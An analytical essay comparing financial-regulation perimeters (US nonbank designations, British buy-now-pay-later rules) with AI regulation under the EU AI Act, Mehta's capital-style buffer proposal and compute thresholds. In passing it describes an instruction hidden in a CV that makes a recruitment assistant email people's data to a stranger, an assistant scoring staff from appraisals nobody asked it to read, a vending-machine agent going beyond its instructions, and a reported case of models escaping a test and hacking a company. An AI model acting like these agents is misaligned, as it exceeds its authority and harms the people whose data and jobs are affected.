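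Apart from market infrastructure such as clearing houses, the Council has designated four firms. None is still designated. The sizes below come from Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*

| Firm | Designated | How the designation ended | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | Council removed it in 2017 | Assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016 |
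| GE Capital | July 2013 | Council removed it in 2016 | Sold $272 billion of assets from 2012 to 2016 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | Council removed it in 2018 | Grew |
| MetLife | December 2014 | Court struck it down in 2016 | Spun off about $220 billion of assets in 2017 |

Designation may have encouraged some of these firms to shrink, most clearly GE Capital, but the evidence is mixed. AIG did most of its restructuring before the Council designated it. MetLife spun off its assets after winning in court, although the government did not drop its appeal until January 2018. Prudential grew, and the Council released it anyway, partly because it had reduced its borrowing and its exposure to the largest banks.

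MetLife won because of how the Council reached its decision. Judge Rosemary Collyer called the process "fatally flawed", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016). The Council had not analyzed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, although its own guidelines had led firms to expect such an analysis. It had also ignored what designation would cost the company, as AP's *Judge: Govt wrongly ignored costs to MetLife of threat tag* reports. The ruling did not decide whether MetLife's failure would have endangered the financial system.

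The Council has rewritten its guidance repeatedly since then. In 2019 it committed to addressing risky activities first, through the existing regulators, and designating a firm only if that was not enough. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely the firm was to get into financial trouble. It dropped all three commitments in 2023, under a new administration, and proposed to restore them in March 2026, under the next administration.

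The 2026 proposal also raises the threshold. Under the 2023 approach, a threat meant something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposed test requires a threat of "severe damage" to the broader economy. Before designating a firm, the Council would also tell the firm or its regulators how they could remove the threat. The Council was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). An account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes only on a budget and the previous minutes.

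There is a reasonable case for starting with activities, because if the Council designates one firm, undesignated rivals can sell the same products without the added costs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes this concern in its summary of the proposal. The concern is another example of Goodhart's boundary problem, with the line drawn around a single company.

But the Council can only recommend activity-based rules to other regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, written after the last designation had ended, counted one such recommendation, a 2012 request for money market fund reforms. The securities regulator adopted reforms in 2014. The 2026 proposal would let the Council ask an agency for a written response by a deadline, which would add some pressure but leave the decision to the agency. Three advocacy groups object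 in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms.

In practice the Council had stopped designating firms long before, and it has not designated a nonbank of this kind since MetLife in 2014. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators, found that the designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. Its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation, and the auditors suggested changing the charter.

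Other committees kept monitoring risks, and there may have been no firm that deserved designation, so it would be unfair to call the lack of designations simple neglect. Insurers, for instance, sell far fewer products that customers can cash in on demand than banks do. Still, the 2023 guidance made designation easier, and the Council didn't designate any firms under it either. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a user threshold, which gives officials less discretion to delay designation.

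### Buy-now-pay-later credit in Britain

Britain recently extended its financial regulation to buy-now-pay-later credit, which had grown under an exemption. This credit lets shoppers split the price of a purchase into, say, three interest-free payments, and the lender usually earns its money by charging the shop a fee. British law had long exempted interest-free credit from consumer credit rules if customers repaid it within a year in no more than twelve instalments. The exemption covered many ordinary payment plans. Online lenders such as Klarna and Clearpay then built a mass-market business that met the same conditions.

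In February 2021, a review for the FCA led by Christopher Woolard recommended regulating buy-now-pay-later lenders urgently, and the government agreed the same day. It consulted that October and published draft legislation in February 2023, but the plan stalled. A new government consulted again in October 2024 and completed the legislation in July 2025. The rules have applied since 15 July 2026. Lenders now need the FCA's permission and must check that customers can afford to repay, and customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

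The process took five years and five months. The FCA and the lenders needed only the last twelve months to write the detailed rules and prepare for them, so most of the delay came from the government. Meanwhile, the market grew from £2.7 billion in 2020 to more than £13 billion in 2024.

This was slow for a change that governments of both main parties supported. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023), a history of the US banking perimeter, may offer part of the explanation. It describes a pattern in which outside firms compete with banks, banks press for rules on their competitors or fewer rules for themselves, and lawmakers finally act after a scandal or crisis. The paper doesn't present this pattern as a fixed law, but the pattern fits the British delay fairly well, because no buy-now-pay-later lender had failed badly enough to force the government to hurry.

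The new rules still exempt shops that offer their own interest-free credit, so an outside lender might try to use the exemption by buying the shoes and reselling them to the customer on credit. The legislation includes a provision against this, which suggests that its drafters expected something like Kane's cycle.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The point about combinations applies to AI agents with little change. At stage 5, for example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that tricks the recruitment assistant into emailing other people's details to a stranger. The assistant could not do this if it could only read records or only send email. An employer that approves permissions one at a time could miss this risk, just as a regulator could by writing separate rules for loans and deposits.

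The comparison is weaker in other respects. Financial firms often cross a line to avoid a cost, whereas people usually change an AI tool because they want a feature. This probably makes drift easier to govern, as long as someone warns users when a change would bring new legal duties. A recruiter warned that connecting applicants' files would bring such duties might well stop and ask the legal department, while a bank that had set out to avoid them would look for another route.

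This advantage may not last. Vendors have had little reason to avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties because those duties don't apply yet. Once they do, a vendor could save money by designing or describing a product so that it falls just outside a high-risk category. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health already has a similar effect.

Lack of information is a bigger problem. Banks regularly report their balance sheets to supervisors, but no authority collects the permissions that employers give their agents. A regulator therefore can't count how many assistants have moved from reading files to sending email, let alone how many send it without approval, which makes drift harder to govern. Balance sheets also have a built-in check, since assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that AI capability has no such equation to audit.

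The gap may be smaller than it looks, because supervisors don't have a complete picture of finance either. Pessoa argues that they need a clearer map of the links between banks and nonbanks, and the FSB's members struggled even to identify private credit funds. Permissions, by contrast, already exist as software settings, which an employer could export far more cheaply than a bank can prepare its accounts. A connection to an email service also usually leaves records with both the assistant's vendor and the email provider, which an auditor could compare. Regulators mainly lack a rule requiring anyone to report this information. Even with the settings, they would still struggle to tell whether a recruiter reads each email carefully or just presses the button.

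Another difference is that financial activity usually moves to another firm, while an AI product changes in place. The owners of nonbank banks had to apply for charters to use a gap in the law, and regulators could count the applications. The employer's assistant goes from stage 1 to stage 5 under the same name and contract, and no step requires an application, so regulators are less likely to notice the change.

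But once regulators do notice, their job is easier because the vendor and the employer are the same firms as before and already have duties under the Act. Regulators don't have to extend their powers to a new kind of company. The IMF's grid also suggests requiring the employer to keep track of all its AI tools. Rules on a whole firm continue to apply when it takes up a new activity, so this duty would still cover the assistant at stage 5. Ant Group is a warning, though, because it also changed in place and the authorities still waited until it was very large before acting.

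Fast drift is harder to govern, because a regulator that starts writing a rule after each new feature appears will nearly always be late. ChatGPT gained web search, a connection to medical records and always-on agents within 23 months, about a third of the time Britain took to regulate one kind of loan. Mehta similarly contrasts AI developers' capabilities, which change over weeks or quarters, with credit cycles, which last for years.

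But a vendor can also turn off a permission for every customer in one update, whereas a bank can't cancel the thirty-year mortgages it has already made. Regulators could therefore agree in advance what a vendor must switch off and under what conditions. A rollback still can't undo an agent's past actions, such as rejecting an applicant. Some customers will also have built their work around the feature, so Kane's squatters' rights could develop faster in software than they did in banking.

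Banking regulation also differs in what a firm gets for accepting it. Di Lucido and colleagues describe the banking perimeter as a set of rights as well as restrictions. A bank accepts supervision and in return may take deposits, usually with the government insurance that Congress used to close the nonbank bank gap. An AI vendor gives up no comparable right by keeping its product out of the high-risk category. Large customers could create a similar incentive by buying only assessed products, but a small employer that wants a cheap assistant may not care whether it has been assessed.

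### A proposal modelled on bank capital rules

Mehta's paper is the most detailed recent attempt to borrow from financial regulation. It covers AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, for instance to do research, because existing rules mainly apply when a product is released. Under the proposal, a developer with a riskier system would have to provide a larger safety "buffer", just as a riskier bank must hold more capital. The buffer could consist of more testing and independent audits, tighter limits on the system's tools and network access, or slower deployment.

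The size of the buffer would depend on three measures. One adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. Another scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The third, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

The score is the product of C, the effective computation used in training, A, the system's autonomy, and R, its reach into other systems and users. A and R are both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has C = 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 0.1, which gives a score of 5 × 10^24. If the developer connects it to many more internal systems and R rises to 0.4, the score quadruples to 2 × 10^25, although the model is the same. The government body that coordinates the scheme would recalculate the score whenever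 a system's reach changed. Recalculating is an improvement on a single assessment before launch, and it could also work for drift in other settings.

Mehta would also apply the strict rules only to frontier projects and the main suppliers of computing power, and would let the thresholds move as the field advances. This would make it harder for developers to stay just below a threshold, as some American banks did when the threshold was fixed at $10 billion in assets.

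Moving the line creates its own problems. The autonomy scale ends at the most autonomous system observed so far. Suppose a system has an autonomy factor of 0.8 and a rival then builds one with twice the autonomy of the previous leader. The older system's factor falls to 0.4 and its ECAR halves, although it is just as dangerous as before. The coordinator could correct this with a minimum score, but the paper proposes one only for reach. A movable line also makes it harder for developers to predict next year's duties.

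Developers might also game the measures, which Mehta considers the most important structural weakness. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators responded with a floor. If the standard method gives a bank $100 of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $60, the bank must count at least $72.50. Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits. These would help, but the tables don't exist yet, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether an agent's autonomy is 0.4 or 0.6, a difference that alone would raise the score by half.

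The paper also proposes a designation for "systemically important" AI developers. The Oversight Council's record is discouraging, and Mehta acknowledges that its guidance has changed with the political cycle. A designated developer would have good reason to sue, as MetLife did, and would probably challenge the measurements first. Neither of the two US agencies that Mehta would put in charge can require reports, so the proposal starts as a voluntary pilot that developers could decline to join.

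The strongest criticism, which Mehta raises in the paper, is that ratios and tiers could make AI oversight look rigorous even though it lacks the reliable data that bank supervisors have, and officials might then relax when they shouldn't. Mehta proposes treating the measures as estimates and testing them in exercises, such as a simulated insider theft, before anyone relies on them. That is sensible, but nobody has run the exercises yet. AI also has no equivalent of a lender of last resort, the role a central bank plays when it lends to sound banks in a panic, because no institution could provide a comparable rescue after a misaligned system had spread.

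Even a successful pilot would not cover the recruitment assistant, because an employer uses it outside the developer's company. Mehta describes released products as a natural second phase. In that phase, the assistant's ECAR would rise at stage 5, when the recruiters turn off approvals. It might hardly change at stage 3, when the assistant starts to compare job applicants, because the formula does not include what people use a system for.

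## Triggers based on what the system is used for

Unlike Mehta's formula, the EU AI Act's test for high-risk systems depends mainly on what a system is for. If two assistants run on the same model with the same permissions, but one summarises contracts and the other ranks job applicants, only the second is high-risk. This distinction is sensible because a bad summary usually does less harm than a bad hiring decision. But somebody has to state what a system is for, which is difficult for a general assistant because people can use it for almost anything.

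### The Act's test in order

The most detailed account of the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026). As of early December, the May wording still appears to be the latest, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not include final guidelines among the developments reported on 24 November.

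A provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. To qualify, software must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a payroll program that only applies fixed formulas does not qualify. The staff assistant qualifies at all five stages because it runs on a large language model. It can be harder to tell whether older software qualifies. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that financial firms still struggle to decide which of their models count as AI systems.

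The provider then has to identify the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Comparing job applicants and comparing suppliers are therefore different purposes, even if the software works the same way. The provider must make this judgement before the product goes on the market, so a product can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Under the Act's definition, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" falls outside the intended purpose.

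A purpose can make a system high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law, which applies if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Some medical software falls into this group. The other is through Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
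- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list is closed, although the Commission can add uses by secondary legislation and must review the list every year. A system can work in one of these areas without having a listed use. In the Commission's examples, software that ranks CVs for an employer is on the list, but software that helps a job seeker tailor a CV to a vacancy is not. The job seeker's software may also affect who gets an interview, but the job seeker controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

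Human involvement makes no difference at this point. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It would be odd if a provider could avoid the category by promising that oversight. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, wants the final guidelines to take a system's level of autonomy into account. That would keep some tools whose users check every result out of the high-risk category, but classification would then depend on how carefully each customer's staff checked the results.

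The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to December 2027, came into force on 27 July, according to FPF (2026). Providers still lack most of the technical standards they were waiting for. According to the European Parliament briefing, one standard, on quality management, was finished as of October.

### Exceptions and "material influence"

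A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3). It needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. An audit of anonymised hiring records could qualify.
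- It performs a preparatory task, such as sorting applicants' degrees into standard categories.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Most serious hiring tools therefore can't use the exceptions, because judging whether an applicant can do a job is almost by definition profiling. Some tools that never judge applicants also lose the exceptions. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks whether recruiters are departing from past hiring patterns. This might qualify for the third exception, except that the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

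The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for those reasons, order changes, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

The exceptions are meant for systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Under the European Commission's strict interpretation, a tool for evaluating candidates fails this test if it appreciably influences the process, for instance by moving some applicants up a list, even if it does not determine who gets the job. Suppose a tool ranks 40 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top five CVs. The recruiter decides on those five, but the ranking has in effect rejected the other 35.

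Another recruiter might read all forty CVs and look at the ranking only afterwards. The tool influences that recruiter much less, but its provider has to classify it before either recruiter buys it. The draft mostly avoids this problem by treating scores and rankings as influential however the recruiter uses them. DLA Piper expects borderline cases to remain, because tools sold as "support functions" can drive outcomes in practice, especially when an employer uses them to screen many people.

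The draft is more helpful on products that gain a function. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, or also evaluates CVs against the description and recommends candidates, it is high-risk. A vendor could make either change in an ordinary product update, and the recruiter might see it as a small convenience.

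### Assistants sold for any purpose

The most disputed part of the draft is paragraph 12, on systems with many possible uses. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat the high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". For example, excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows a recruiter using the product.

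Two days after the draft EU guidelines were published, Smith (2026) pointed out in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that they change what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. By the time the consultation closed, business groups were warning that the draft could put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, as Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*.

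The software industry group BSA makes the fullest version of this objection in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general system, so a rule that counts all the uses a provider has not blocked turns a test of the system's purpose into a test of its capability. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

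BSA's reading goes further than the text. Paragraph 12 is about how a provider presents its product. The limits on use should be clear and consistent "across all materials", but the provider does not have to make the excluded uses impossible. BSA does have a point about the word "foreseeable", because the Act also uses foreseeability to describe misuse, which is supposed to fall outside the intended purpose. DIHK also wants a clearer distinction between intended purpose and misuse.

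A member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts that advises the Commission, defends the paragraph. Writing as abeldantas in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, the member calls the industry argument a straw man because a capable system stays out of the category if its provider genuinely excludes high-risk uses. Companies already train chatbots to refuse to help with bombs and bioweapons, so the member argues that they could block other uses too.

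The comparison with bombs is somewhat hasty, because a request for bomb instructions is suspicious whoever sends it, while a request to compare three people's CVs could come from a recruiter or from someone choosing conference speakers. Refusing all such requests would annoy many people with harmless purposes, and a model that asked about the purpose would have to take the user's answer on trust.

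The argument about marketing is stronger. A provider can accept the high-risk duties or sell a version that excludes high-risk uses, but abeldantas objects to companies selling a product for every use while skipping the duties that some of those uses carry. DLA Piper notes that many providers explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. Paragraph 12 would therefore cover most general assistants as companies now sell them, though a company could still sell one that falls outside it.

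That would still be a large change, and expensive for some vendors. A small firm that sells a general assistant to architects might have to put it through the full high-risk assessment even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. The firm could cheaply avoid this by rewriting its materials without changing the product, so the paragraph might affect how companies describe their assistants more than what the assistants do.

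### Linked tools and agents

A provider might also try to avoid the category by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. One module could extract skills from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could sort the results. The European Commission would assess the three together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption. The draft extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

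This is a good answer to the problem of combinations, which also arose with financial activities. Each of a provider's steps can look procedural, yet together they can produce a rejection. The draft excludes parts that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision, so an employer's spell-checker does not become high-risk just because a recruiter uses it.

However, paragraph 75 covers linked actions only if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and paragraph 90 does not clearly repeat that condition when it denies the exceptions to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". A literal reading of paragraph 90 could make an interview-scheduling tool high-risk because an agent operates it, even if nothing in the chain evaluates applicants. The Commission probably did not intend this and could fix it with one clause.

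BSA objects to the same paragraphs for a different reason. Suppose one company sells a tool that converts CVs into a standard format, and another company builds it into a ranking product. BSA fears that the first company would take on high-risk duties because of a decision it did not make and may not know about. It argues that the Act already assigns those duties to whoever puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use. It also argues that "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could extend to a whole business process. The draft treats the combined product as a single system, which suggests that one provider could answer for it, but the draft does not make this clear.

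### How use-based tests work in practice

The best-known attempt to apply the Act's categories to a large set of real systems predates these guidelines. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 systems that businesses used or could use. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

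The study used drafts of the Act, because the legislature had not finished it, and did not randomly sample the systems on the market. The final exceptions and the 2026 examples should settle some of the unclear cases, particularly in hiring, where the examples are detailed. But the systems in the study had fairly definite uses. A general assistant is harder to classify, because its provider has to decide which of its possible uses to count before comparing them with the list.

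New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, leaves firms to judge whether their own use of a tool is covered. The law applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool counts as substantially assisting only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer that gives a tool's score slightly less weight than an interview can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply.

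Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some probably used no such tool and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. The paper calls the absence of documents "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law.

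The city had trouble telling them apart too. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. Complaints were also a poor source of information, since applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline were misdirected.

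The EU's version should leave more evidence than New York's. A provider that claims an Article 6(3) exception has to register it, so an authority can see who has claimed one and ask why. Human review can often take a ranking tool out of the category in New York, but not in the EU. However, a provider that decides its product has no listed use doesn't have to register anything, and to outsiders it would look much like the New York employers that disclose nothing.

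Colorado offers less evidence because its law has not yet applied. The state's 2024 AI law covered systems that, when deployed, make or are a substantial factor in making a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or housing. That trigger depended less on a provider's statement than the EU's does, because it was based on the system's role in use. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law still covers consequential decisions but focuses on telling people about the technology and explaining decisions that go against them.

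### The staff assistant under the EU test

The result for the employer's assistant depends heavily on how its vendor describes it. The table assumes that the 2026 draft becomes final without changes and that the high-risk duties already apply.

| Stage | What changes | Vendor's materials clearly exclude high-risk uses | Vendor presents the assistant as suitable for any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers questions about pasted text | Not high-risk | High-risk |
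| 2 | Searches the web and company files | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| 3 | Compares job applicants | High-risk once recruitment becomes its purpose | High-risk |
| 4 | Stronger model; sends emails and books interviews | Still high-risk | High-risk |
| 5 | Approvals are off | Still high-risk | High-risk |

Under the first description, the assistant changes category only at stage 3, when the recruitment team connects it to applicants' records. The model and the degree of human control are the same as at stage 2, but the assistant now evaluates candidates, a use listed in Annex III, and profiles them, which rules out the exceptions. Somebody then has to take on a provider's duties, and the vendor may say that they now fall to the employer.

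Even at stage 3, the classification can be unclear. A recruiter who asks which of forty applicants have run a night shift wants a fact that should be in the CVs. The European Commission exempts a system that organises CVs into a searchable database, and says that a tool that only presents facts may fall outside the listed use. But if the recruiter uses the answer as a shortlist, the assistant comes very close to the draft's sourcing tool, a high-risk system that finds profiles matching set criteria. If the recruiter asks who would be best at the job, the use is almost certainly high-risk. All of these questions go into the same text box, so classifying the assistant by the least risky question would be unrealistic.

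By comparison, stages 4 and 5 do not change the category. The new model doesn't matter because the purpose is the same. A tool that only schedules interviews or only acknowledges applications is exempt, but the assistant books interviews based on its own comparisons, and the draft would assess the comparisons and bookings together. When the recruiters turn off approvals at stage 5, the assistant becomes much more independent, but it is already in the high-risk category and there is no higher one for it to enter. With approvals off, however, the employer might be failing its duty of human oversight.

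The test therefore identifies stage 3 quite well if someone recognises the new purpose. The recruiters may not, and a vendor that sees only a new data connection may not know what data it carries.

### Uses that nobody declared

An assistant can also take on a listed use without anyone asking for it. Suppose that at stage 2 a warehouse manager asks the assistant to draft next month's rota with a strong team on every shift. If it works from people's availability and forklift licences, it is probably doing ordinary planning. But it can search the company's files, so it might score staff on last year's appraisals and put those with poor reviews on the least popular shifts. Allocating work based on individual behaviour or personal traits is a listed use under Annex III, and here it would result from the assistant's choice of files rather than a change in the manager's request.

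Agents sometimes go well beyond their instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude offered to deliver products in person, and when people told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. The episode was harmless, but nobody would have included this behavior in a description of the system's purpose written beforehand.

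The Act's test works badly for the rota if the vendor has clearly excluded employment decisions. The vendor's documents define the intended purpose, and the assistant cannot amend them. The manager did not knowingly give the assistant a new purpose either, and may see only the finished rota. Someone would have to read the assistant's log of opened files to discover that it had evaluated the staff. The vendor could reduce the risk by blocking access to personnel files, which would probably help more than adding to the terms of service.

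Critics of paragraph 12 tend to overlook that, in such cases, nobody has to notice when the assistant starts to evaluate people. If the vendor has sold the assistant for any use, it is already high-risk when the manager types the request. The disadvantage is that the same duties apply to a customer whose assistant never opens a personnel file.

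## Triggers based on what the system can do

The EU's high-risk test depends on a system's stated purpose. A capability-based trigger depends on what the model can do, which its developer can examine before any customer has decided how to use it. This helps with general assistants, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. But capability is hard to measure, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute.

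### What counts as training compute

For large language models, engineers commonly estimate training compute, counted in operations, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that the model uses for each token, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The staff assistant's first model might have 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens, so training it would take about 5 × 10^25 operations.

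This formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. The AI Act and California's law also count the computation used in this second stage, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

### The European and American lines

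Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

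The American compute thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

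New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act uses the same 10^26 figure and is scheduled to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California can't quickly change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but an analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to amend the statute to change the definition. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the threshold through secondary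 legislation.

California is under some pressure to make its law stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

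### The original case for counting compute

The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the idea of a compute threshold had spread.

In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using training compute as a trigger because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. Testing for dangerous capabilities is less convenient because the developer has to build the model first. A compute threshold also spares most firms any work, since a company that trains a small model can see at once that it is far below the threshold.

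Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, to find models that deserved closer examination. That examination would determine which safeguards the developer needed. They also expected regulators to update the compute thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed.

California wrote similar priorities into its law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, when the department recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over almost any test of what a model can do, even if the test would identify dangerous models more accurately.

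### Frontier models below the line

Compute has since become a much worse filter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see the training records. Public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. This weakens the argument that outsiders can verify compute, although an auditor with access to a developer's records could estimate it more accurately.

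A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, because training one model above that threshold is enough. But the law requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so that requirement wouldn't cover a capable model trained with less compute.

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed the limits of this finding in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, so the low figures don't result from leaving out part of the training. However, Vladimir Nesov noted that Kaplan's claim concerns "most" models and is consistent with the largest ones having used more. The 10^26 line may therefore still cover the strongest models. Nesov also guessed that training methods introduced in 2026 make compute about three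 times as effective. If so, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to match a model that once took 3 × 10^26, and a similar model trained with slightly less compute would fall below the line.

A lower threshold would cover more of these models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations because it was about 100 times below the leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken the first part of this objection, since a frontier model that took less than 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The worry about smaller developers is still reasonable, because a threshold low enough to cover every strong model will also cover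 some weaker ones from firms that can't easily afford the paperwork.

Models also become more capable in ways that training compute doesn't measure. A reasoning model may compare forty CVs better if it spends ten minutes on them instead of a few seconds, but its training compute stays the same. Tools have a similar effect. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents with basic setups and for agents with optimised tools, prompts and supporting software, because the setup alone can change how well an agent performs. Developers have since published far more tools that let agents act, so tools probably add more capability now.

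Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but it is hard to say how much of recent progress came from each. The law counts the computation used for reinforcement learning but not for the longer reasoning it makes possible, so a compute threshold captures only part of the improvement.

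### Testing capability directly

The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a strong model even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold. The Commission first considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and number of users. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in such a designation.

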